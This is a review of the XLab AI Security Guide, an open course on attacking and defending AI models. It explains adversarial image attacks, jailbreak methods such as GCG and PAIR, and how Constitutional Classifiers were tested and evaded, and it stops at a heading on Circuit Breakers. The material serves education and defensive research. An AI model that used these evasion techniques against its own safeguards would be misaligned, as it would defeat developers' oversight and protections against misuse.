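# The UChicago XLab AI Security Guide: an open course on attacking and defending AI models

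## Who made the guide, what it covers and how it was received

The XLab AI Security Guide is a free online course on how people attack AI models and how developers can defend them. A small team at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) wrote it for students and early-career researchers. Each page explains a research paper in the style of a blog post. Many pages also have a replication notebook, which combines text and runnable code, where the student rebuilds a small version of the paper's result. The pages build on one another and get harder, but a researcher who needs a single topic can go straight to it.

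Ordinary software follows instructions written by a programmer, and a break-in usually exploits a mistake in those instructions. A modern AI model gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers (the model's parameters, or weights) until the outputs look right. Nobody writes a rule for each possible input, so nobody can find the flaw by reading the rules. An attacker can search for inputs where training failed to produce the intended behaviour. An attacker who has a copy of the model can also change its parameters directly.

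The makers define AI security as the attacks and defences unique to AI systems, but note that others use the term differently. Under their definition, stopping a thief from copying a company's model weights is ordinary computer security, so the guide leaves it out. In practice the two overlap, because a thief who stole the weights could try everything in the guide's last unit.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The standard case is a photograph with changes too faint to notice that make a model label it as something else. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Attackers work white-box if they have access to the model's internals, and black-box if they can only send inputs and see the outputs. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters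 of an open-weight model, so every attacker can work white-box on it.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to teach refusals, and outsiders can use it to remove them. The second use is a form of model tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activity, rather than its input, to remove its safeguards. Researchers score most of these attacks by attack success rate, the share of test attempts that get the result the attacker wanted. A low rate can be misleading, because a defence may stop every attack its designers tried and still fail against an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of that defence.

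### The laboratory and the team

Daniel Holz, a physicist who works on black holes and gravitational waves, founded XLab to study existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival. Holz also chairs the board that helps set the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' Doomsday Clock, according to the University of Chicago biography *Daniel Holz*. The laboratory works on nuclear war, climate change and engineered pathogens as well as AI, and Holz thinks the threats are hard to separate. In Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), Holz describes the worry about AI as "generally AI plus something else" and gives nuclear command, infrastructure, cyberattacks and disinformation as examples.

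XLab teaches an undergraduate class called "Are we doomed?" and hopes one day to offer a degree. Its best-known programme is a summer research fellowship, which has taken more than 100 students since 2022, according to Holz. For 2025 the University of Chicago advertised ten weeks on campus with a stipend of $7,500 plus housing and meals, or $9,500 for fellows who lived elsewhere. In 2026 the stipend rose to $10,000, with housing and meals for all fellows, and technical fellows received another $4,000 for computing.

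The makers created the guide after noticing that some of XLab's fellows were held back by how little they knew of the tools, and that many applicants to this fellowship were rejected because they could not show the technical skill needed for hands-on research in AI security or safety. Neither group had an obvious place to learn these skills.

Public records show outside grants to XLab but don't link any of them to the guide. The Future of Life Institute's grant notice, *The University of Chicago* (2023), lists $380,000 to help XLab draw students and faculty into the subject through the summer programme, undergraduate classes and a postdoctoral post. Good Ventures' notice, *University of Chicago* (2025), lists $244,728 to support XLab and describes its summer fellowship. This was one of two grants, totalling $380,800, that Open Philanthropy recommended to the university and the Berkeley Existential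 Risk Initiative. Neither notice mentions a course on AI security, and the guide's makers credit only XLab for support. The grants helped keep XLab running, but it is unclear whether any of the money went to the guide itself.

Zephaniah Roe, then a Chicago student, announced the guide's first major release and gave a university address for questions. Roe posted as zroe1, an account that now carries Roe's full name. The four members of the XLab AI Security Team signed an earlier post: Roe, Jack Sanderson, Julian Huang and Piyush Garodia. In it they describe testing gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but withhold the prompts and code behind their attack. They also say that the team is building a course on AI security and that a beta version is open to readers. These four are the safest names to attach to the guide, but the post shows only that they were building it at that stage,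 and others may have written pages since.

The guide's beta was probably online by late summer or early autumn 2025, since OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b that August and the team wrote while the model was still new. The first major release came later, but before XLab's call for 2026 summer fellows, which closed in March 2026.

### What the course contains

The first major release had four sections. The opening section introduces the course and includes a note on ethics and instructions for running the code.

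The second section is about image classifiers, models that label pictures. It teaches five attacks, starting with the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest and simplest ways to make an adversarial example. It also shows how researchers measure a classifier's robustness, and includes an exercise in which students analyse a defence called "obfuscated gradients" to see why it fails.

The third section covers nine approaches to jailbreaking language models and six defences, which range from filters that flag improbable text to classifiers that screen a conversation. The fourth section, on model tampering, covers the risks of open-weight models, ways to remove a model's refusals, and safeguards meant to survive tampering. Two longer essays accompany it. One discusses what researchers have learned from testing how durable such safeguards are. The other explains why fine-tuning attacks work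 and how a developer who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose can avoid undoing its safety training.

When the guide was released, its makers promised that a fifth section, on security evaluations, was "coming soon". They were also still writing a page on adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to withstand them. In later posts, Roe writes about other projects and does not announce the section or the page.

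The notebooks rely on a Python package named xlab-security, which XLab distributes through PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Its MIT licence lets anyone reuse the code. The package's public description is a placeholder that lists only one feature, a function that prints a greeting to confirm that the installation worked. The download is 2.8 megabytes, much larger than that function would require, so the package evidently contains more than the description lists. The version number, 0.1.13, suggests that the team revised the package several times but did not consider it finished.

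Students need some knowledge of machine learning before they start, and a page on the site sets out how much. The makers expect them to learn to implement algorithms from papers in PyTorch, the library that most AI researchers use, and to load and run models from Hugging Face, a site where people share them. Students should also gain the mathematical intuition behind the attacks and a practical understanding of how language models work. The makers aim to prepare students for XLab's own fellowship, a similar mentored programme called MATS, or a job with a professor.

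The makers also hope to teach judgement. In AI security, one group after another has proposed a defence that others then broke, and the makers think that a student who has rebuilt enough broken defences will start to sense which new ones might last. This is plausible, and it is the best argument for using notebooks rather than summaries, but it is much harder to check whether students have gained that judgement than whether their code runs.

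Roe's comments elsewhere may help explain why a student would spend so much time on material for beginners. Writing as zroe1 about Chicago's student AI safety group, Roe argued that giving very junior people their first research experience was among the most useful things the group did. Roe estimated that this could make a student ready for a job in the field about a year sooner, though getting there would still take three years or more. Roe admitted to a bias, since the argument suits anyone who expects transformative AI to arrive late enough for the training to be useful.

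The makers chose papers using two criteria. The first is relevance to existential risk, meaning that a paper should expose or repair a weakness that could lead to a serious threat to humanity. The usual way a jailbreak could lead to catastrophe is through misuse, where someone gets a model to help with a nuclear weapon or a new virus. Work by Andy Arditi and colleagues on how refusal operates inside a model scored highly on this criterion. The second is usefulness for teaching, which favours foundational papers and papers that illustrate ideas that later work depends on. The 2015 paper on adversarial examples by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues did well on this criterion.

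A paper could be included for meeting just one criterion. This matters most for the section on images, because fooling an image classifier will not help anyone build a weapon. The makers concede that the classical material may not bear directly on existential risk, but they include it because the later attacks grew out of it. Readers who care only about catastrophic misuse therefore have to trust that this fairly long detour is useful.

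### Was good teaching material scarce?

The makers justify the guide by pointing to a lack of learning material on AI security. They say many AI safety papers have a readable summary on a forum or a coding exercise in ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, whose open curriculum is a common way into technical safety research. Papers on AI security mostly had neither. Their example is the 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues that introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for a string of apparent nonsense that gets a model to comply with a request when added to it. The paper had thousands of citations and coverage in the *New York Times* but, according to the makers, no good blog post and no coding exercise.

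They do not present ARENA as a rival. They say that security work requires different skills from, for example, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the computations inside a model are doing. A student could finish a course in one and have little idea how to begin the other.

Universities, however, were already teaching much of the same subject. In autumn 2025, Northeastern University's *CY 4100* covered attacks on classifiers and generative models, along with the privacy of training data. That same term, Wenger taught a graduate course at Duke that began with adversarial attacks and moved on to the newer problems of generative AI. Harvard's AI safety course that autumn covered adversarial robustness and jailbreaks in its third week, with a guest lecture by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who helped build the field.

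More courses followed in 2026. Chalmers' *AISec* (2026), a doctoral course in Sweden, ran from March to June with room for 20 students. Swarthmore College scheduled an autumn seminar with weekly labs and a session combining the attacking and defending sides. By October, Geller (2026) reported in *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education* that student interest in AI safety was growing rapidly and that colleges were rushing to prepare people for the new careers.

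None of this quite refutes the makers. Students elsewhere can't take the courses at Duke or Chalmers, and Wenger's course centred on discussing papers, whereas the guide has students rebuild them. Coverage also varies over time. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026) lists 13 sessions for the autumn, none with jailbreaks or adversarial robustness in its title, although other sessions deal with cyber capabilities and open-source models. XLab's students also had a gap on their own campus. In the spring of 2026, the University of Chicago's computer security course gave the subject a single lecture, and according to its slides, even a year-long sequence would not cover everything.

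Other free self-study material is stronger evidence against the claim, which needs to be narrowed. *Hands-On Adversarial AI* (Tirmazi and Tirmazi, 2025) provides open notebooks on adversarial machine learning and a manual for instructors. Its unit on adversarial examples, *Part 3*, is designed to take two to three hours and draws on the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues that is central to the guide's section on images. Loyola University Chicago's *Welcome to SecureAI* is even closer to the guide in format, with 12 self-paced workshops on security and privacy for AI systems that include recorded panels, readings and notebooks that students run themselves.

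So a beginner who wanted to learn how to fool an image classifier could find help without XLab. The argument that such help is scarce is much stronger for the guide's third and fourth sections, which explain recent papers on jailbreaks and model tampering one at a time and provide exercises based on them.

The guide's announced contents omit three topics that the university courses cover. Wenger's syllabus includes backdoor attacks, in which somebody plants a hidden trigger during training, and membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Swarthmore's schedule has a class on extracting memorised training data from language models. Leaving out the last two, which concern privacy, makes sense for people who choose papers by their relevance to existential risk.

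The absence of prompt injection is harder to explain. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a model that reads the text obeys them. The makers' list also leaves out attacks on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line, even though Chicago's single lecture covered such attacks. The makers say that the site has topics and pages beyond those on their list, so the guide may still cover these subjects.

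### Reception

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of the guide. XLab has not released a count of its users, and PyPI does not display download figures on the page for the guide's software. The makers asked for comments through a link at the foot of every page and opened a Slack channel where students could get help with the exercises, but they have not published any feedback.

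One reader replied to the announcement with an argument about the field, but did not assess the quality of the course's notebooks. The reader wrote that attack tends to be easier than defence in this kind of setting, because an attacker can search a huge number of possibilities for one that works, while the defender has to cover them all. Cryptographers deliberately design systems so that attacking is harder than defending. The reader concluded that people worried about a scheming AI should take the attacker's side wherever they can, for instance by using automated jailbreaking to get a confession from it. The idea is interesting, and it gives the guide's techniques a use that its makers did not advertise.

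XLab's own call for 2026 fellows is slightly more telling, because it does not mention the guide by name. Roe, who was not directly involved in running the programme, posted the call after the guide's release. XLab wrote that it expected fellows with technical projects to have completed "ARENA or similar material". The guide may well count as similar material, but its makers had built it with this fellowship's applicants in mind, and the call was the one place where all of those applicants would look. Perhaps the people who wrote the call wanted a general grounding in AI safety and thought the guide too specialised for that, but an oversight would explain the omission just as well.

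Roe has meanwhile moved from teaching papers to checking them. Roe argued that nobody was systematically reviewing and verifying the experimental work in AI safety, and sought funding for an organisation to do it. Second Look Research then ran a replication fellowship in the summer of 2026. Its fellows test whether published results hold up, whereas students working through the guide's notebooks expect to reproduce them. One early replication reproduced all three core claims that Stevinson and colleagues had made about small classifiers and the features that adversarial attacks exploit in them. It used an attack that the guide teaches in its section on images.

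## The unit on image classifiers: small changes that fool a model, and a defence that only seems to work

The guide starts with image classifiers, despite their weak link to existential risk, because XLab considers this older work the foundation of the field. Images are also a practical place to start, because an attacker can change a pixel's numerical value by a tiny amount and use calculus to find which changes will do the most damage. Text has no in-between values, and some of the later attacks on language models are attempts to get around that.

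The image problem is also much simpler, and nobody has solved it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues worry in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that if researchers can't secure a classifier for a toy dataset of small pictures in ten categories, securing a large general-purpose model may be impractical or even impossible.

### The fast gradient sign method

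Developers train a classifier by means of a loss, a number that is high when the model's answers are wrong and low when they are right. The training algorithm works out the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and then moves the weights so that the loss falls. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which appeared at a conference the following year, applied the same calculation to the picture. They left the weights alone, computed the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moved every pixel in the direction that makes the loss rise:

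x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the adversarial example, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each gradient entry, so each pixel moves by the full ε, up or down. If the loss is close to a straight line over this short distance, no other change within the limit increases the loss more. The method is fast because it needs only one gradient calculation.

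A linear classifier shows why such small changes add up. It multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results, and the sign of the total decides the label. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, every weight is 0.1 in size (some positive, some negative), and a picture scores +0.6. The attacker changes each input by ε = 0.01, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change takes 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 off the score, so all 1,000 take off 1.0. The score drops to −0.4 and the label flips.

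Random changes of the same size barely move the score, because most of them cancel out. The typical shift is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03, which leaves the score near 0.6. In general, the attack moves the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, while the effect of random noise grows only with the square root of n. The gap between the two therefore widens as the number of inputs grows, and even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs.

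Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A simple linear model that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on the altered ones. A neural network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes here were large, a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits. Training on random noise barely helped, as expected from the arithmetic. Two networks trained this way still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial images.

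They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. The attack has held up better than this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the assumption of linearity and reports that a picture and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces of the network's function. The function also bends more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

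Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a newer, geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They sampled images that an ordinary network confidently labels as a given category, such as cats. Most of these images look like noise to a person. They varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, whereas natural pictures of one category vary along roughly 20. A set that fills so much of the space passes close to every other picture, including pictures of dogs. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were harder to fool. This correlation fits the theory, but it can't show that lowering the dimension of these sets would make networks harder to fool.

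### Stronger attacks, and attacks with less access

The loss of a real network curves, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a pixel is more than ε from its original value, the algorithm moves it back to the limit, which is the "projection". The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their models using 10 steps of 2/255 each, with a total limit of 8/255, and used 40 steps for much of their testing. Pixels normally take whole values from 0 to 255 in each colour, so a limit of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8.

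The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong label, rather than doing as much damage as possible within a fixed limit. An open textbook from eCampusOntario gives the quantity to minimise as D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ), where δ is the change and D measures its size. The function f is low when the model makes the mistake the attacker wants, and c sets how much f counts relative to the size of the change. The search takes longer, but it shows how close the model was to misreading the picture.

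All of these attacks need the model's gradients. An attacker without them can build adversarial examples on a different model and hope that they also fool the target. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this kind of transfer between an ordinary network and one hardened against attack. The hardened network misclassified 19.6% of the images made to fool the ordinary one, and the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the images made to fool the hardened one. An ensemble attack makes transfer more likely by searching for a change that fools several models at once, since such a change probably exploits something that other models share. XLab names a 2017 paper by Liu and colleagues on this kind of transfer as one of its best finds for teaching.

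Square attack needs no substitute model. It changes random square patches of the picture, checks the model's output, and keeps a change only if it brings the model closer to a mistake. This search is crude, but it doesn't use gradients, so it still works against defences that rely on making a model's gradients useless.

### Hiding the gradient

XLab takes the term "obfuscated gradients", which it uses for the failed defence in exercise 2.6.1, from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). The term describes defences whose design leaves an attacker with no useful gradient to follow, although the adversarial examples still exist.

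Thermometer encoding, one of their cases, shows the whole mechanism. The defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. On a ten-step scale, 0.66 and 0.68 both become 1111110000. Because a tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow.

The designers of the defence knew this and wrote a special attack for encoded pictures. A model that combined the encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against that attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. But adversarial examples made on another model cut its accuracy to 67%. An attacker who knows everything about a model should never do worse than one who knows nothing, so the special attack had to be weak.

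Athalye and colleagues then wrote a better attack, using a method they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. They ran each picture forward through the real encoding, but when they worked backwards to get the gradient, they replaced the encoding's staircase function with a smooth one of roughly the same shape. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step but good enough over many steps. The attack cut the model's accuracy to 30%, well below the 50% or so that adversarial training achieved without any encoding. Adding the encoding had made adversarial training less effective, because the attack used in training was too weak to improve the model's robustness much.

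Other defences hid the gradient with randomness. One resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it, and its designers said an attack over all possible arrangements was "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of arrangements, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. A third group of defences passed the picture through so many rounds of processing that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew extremely large as it was computed back through them. One of these, PixelDefend, used a generative model to clean pictures before classification. Its claimed accuracy was 46%, but BPDA reduced it to 9%.

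They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, excluding those with mathematical proofs. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their published claims held up.

The unit also covers defensive distillation, an older example of much the same failure. The developer trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities, softened by a setting called temperature. Once the temperature returns to normal, the second network's probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient almost disappears. The Carlini-Wagner attack can instead use the raw scores that the network computes before converting them to probabilities, because the gradient is intact there. eCampusOntario reports that the attack succeeds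 against distilled networks 100% of the time on both MNIST and CIFAR.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) puts the general point simply: an attack may fail without there being any fewer adversarial examples to find. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that this has happened:

- One large step beats many small ones.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
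- Raising the limit on the size of the change does not raise the success rate.
- Removing the limit altogether still leaves some pictures correctly classified.

A student can check for all five signs in an afternoon. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test, even though some defences hide their gradients without showing the signs. The original paper had warned that the list might be incomplete.

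### Adversarial training and the CIFAR-10 leaderboard

Adversarial training is the defence that has lasted. The developer attacks the model throughout training and looks for the weights that minimise the average, over all pictures, of the highest loss an attacker can cause within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack and cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later researchers switched to projected gradient descent. With 10 steps of attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

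The guide compares such models using *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark set up because researchers kept overestimating their own defences. Its main CIFAR-10 ranking allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it classifies correctly under every change within that limit. Nobody can try every change, so the published figure is the share the model still classified correctly under the attacks someone ran, and the true share may be lower.

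The standard test is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two versions of projected gradient descent, a search for the smallest change that fools the model, and Square. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced it and reported that one of the two gradient attacks alone lowered the published robustness figure in 45 of 49 cases. In a smaller demonstration by Croce and colleagues, which would suit a classroom, one model scores 58% on 50 pictures against plain projected gradient descent and 52% against just two parts of AutoAttack.

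To enter, a defence must also have gradients that are not generally zero, use no randomness, and run no optimisation loop when it classifies a picture. These rules match the three kinds of obfuscated gradient almost exactly.

Even so, a few entries have looked better than they were. RobustBench lists the AutoAttack result beside the best known figure, which takes in any stronger attack that someone has tried:

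| Model | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE, 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |

MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the first model in the table, no longer led once it was attacked with BPDA. The Stable Neural ODE was broken by adversarial examples transferred from the model it was built on, and k-Winners-Take-All mostly by repeated runs of Square. Someone who finishes this unit would know how to try all three attacks. The correction is easy to miss. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still names MeanSparse as the most robust model, based on the AutoAttack column.

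The best robust accuracy is therefore 73.71%, a record set in 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the model that set it first in June 2026. An influential adversarially trained model from 2018 scores 44.04%, so models have improved, but the best one still fails on about a quarter of the pictures.

Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by an amount that depends on the comparison. The leading model is only 1.1 points less accurate than the leaderboard's own undefended model. Bunzel considers that undefended model a weak baseline because the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. The ten most robust models average 5.85 points below that classifier.

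*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises the test, arguing that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically large because even simple detectors catch nearly all of the altered pictures. But detectors have a poor record against attackers who plan for them. One of the seven defences that Athalye and colleagues broke was a detector, and it missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker had not tried to evade it.

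Some of the test pictures may also have no right answer. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the accuracy of current methods will level off at about 90%, however much computing power developers use. They showed people some of the pictures that had fooled their best model and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because in about a tenth of cases the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Reaching that level by scaling up today's methods would take about 25,000 top-end chips running for about 3,000 years.

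## The unit on jailbreaks and defences for language models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker can't make the tiny changes that work on pixels. The guide's third section covers nine ways around this and six defences.

The unit covers four kinds of attack. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), AmpleGCG and dense-to-sparse optimisation search for strings of tokens, usually nonsense, that jailbreak a model when added to a request. PAIR, TAP, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN repeatedly rewrite a readable prompt, as a human jailbreaker would, generally with help from another language model. Visual jailbreaks hide the attack in a picture, where the pixel methods from the previous unit still work. Many-shot jailbreaks fill a very long prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants.

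The course's makers give the GCG paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), as an example of famous work that nobody had taught properly. Its main result is that a string found by attacking one model often works on other models and for other requests. The makers say that nobody knows why.

GCG is also a natural next step after the unit on images, because it combines gradients with random search. It takes far more computation than an image attack, though, with roughly 256,000 queries to the model for a single string. The search produces strings that look like gibberish and stop working if slightly changed, and the first defences exploited both traits.

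### Filtering gibberish and voting on altered copies

A perplexity filter measures how surprising a prompt is to a language model. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the standard formula:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20, and lower probabilities would make it higher. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

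In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter therefore passed all of those requests, leaving the model to refuse them, and caught only what an attacker had added. Across five models, it missed at most 1% of GCG prompts, and a second version that checked the text ten tokens at a time missed none.

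On average, the simple filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, and the other flagged 9%. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many to refuse outright, so they suggested using the filter to trigger further checks. Harmless code, web addresses and mathematics are likely to cause false alarms because they have high perplexity.

An adaptive attacker would look for a string that jailbreaks the model and reads smoothly enough to pass the filter. When Jain and colleagues tried this, GCG struggled to find one, and they wondered whether filters might be stronger for text than they had been for images. But *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) later reported an adaptive search that got past such a filter on a model with strong safety training.

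Perplexity filters do little to stop attackers who write fluent prompts. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that perplexity filtering worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds a defence on the observation that GCG strings usually stop working if someone changes about a tenth of their characters. The defence makes several copies of each prompt, alters random characters in each copy, and runs all the copies through the model. A judging program decides which responses are jailbroken, and the system returns one of the responses from the majority side.

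Voting helps only when a typical altered copy is more likely than not to be blocked. Suppose there are five copies, each independently blocked with probability 0.7, and the attack fails if at least three are blocked. The chance of exactly three is 0.309, of four 0.360 and of five 0.168, so the vote blocks the attack with probability 0.84. If each copy is blocked with probability only 0.4, the vote blocks the attack with probability 0.32, which is worse than using a single altered copy. With eleven copies, the gap widens, and the two probabilities become 0.92 and 0.25.

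GCG strings easily meet that condition. The attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna, an open-weight model, and 51% of the time on Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both figures to below 1%. However, PAIR's requests are fluent, so they are still clear with a few typing errors. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. It still did better against PAIR than the perplexity filter.

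Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attack and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. But the adaptive attack was a version of GCG, so it produced the same kind of fragile string. Running N copies of a prompt also takes N times as many queries, and altering the text makes the model less useful. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) criticises this trade-off and proposes rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning.

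### Screening the conversation

Llama Guard is a separate language model that labels users' messages and a chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe. SafeDecoding works while the chatbot is writing. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a list of probabilities, and *SafeAligner* (2024) describes SafeDecoding as using a second, specially trained model to adjust those probabilities.

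Constitutional Classifiers, developed by Anthropic for its Claude models, follow the same approach as Llama Guard, and researchers have tested them much more heavily than anything else in the unit. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain English. For chemical weapons, for example, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

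A model without safety training then wrote thousands of requests and answers, both permitted and forbidden. The team added translations, paraphrases, known jailbreaks and machine-generated attacks, and a large amount of harmless text to limit false alarms. When a new threat appears, they can edit the list and generate new training data.

One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer. The answer classifier learns to predict after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through.

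To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a subject. It set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. Another model scored the answers, and an answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

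None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, the best participant succeeded on six questions across all their reports. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product.

A second version, with smaller classifiers and better training data, was much more practical. On a large set of automatically generated attacks about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. People had not yet attacked this version directly.

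In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public jailbreak challenge with eight questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and four teams shared $55,000. One of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak.

The programmer Simon Willison objected to the goal of the original test because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that making a weapon takes many steps and that a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps has about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten answers. They acknowledge that this calculation assumes the steps are independent and equally hard. The argument also offers little reassurance about an expert who is stuck on one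 step.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two general weaknesses in the first generation of classifiers. Attackers could scatter a request among harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent on its own. Both methods can make the model less capable. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The difference worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

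The first repair replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. This made serious jailbreaks rarer but took 50% more compute. A second change put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it, so that only suspicious conversations reached the exchange classifier.

In the final system, the first classifier is a linear probe. It needs almost no extra computation because it reuses numbers that Claude has already computed while writing. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a harmfulness score. During training, the scores are averaged over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't get a conversation flagged. About 5.5% of conversations go on to the larger classifier, and the final decision combines both scores.

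Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as serious if it gets at least half the detail of an unguarded model on more than five of eight questions:

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
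| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and convincing. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in security is less certain because the counts of serious attacks are small. The final system had one in 198,000 attempts. At the first generation's rate, that many attempts would have produced between three and four, and at the two-stage system's rate, fewer than two.

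Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%. But when the team measured a first-generation system alongside the others, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Participants in the two-stage system's bounty programme had also found none, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A system with no known universal jailbreak may therefore still have one that other testers could find.

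### Circuit Breakers

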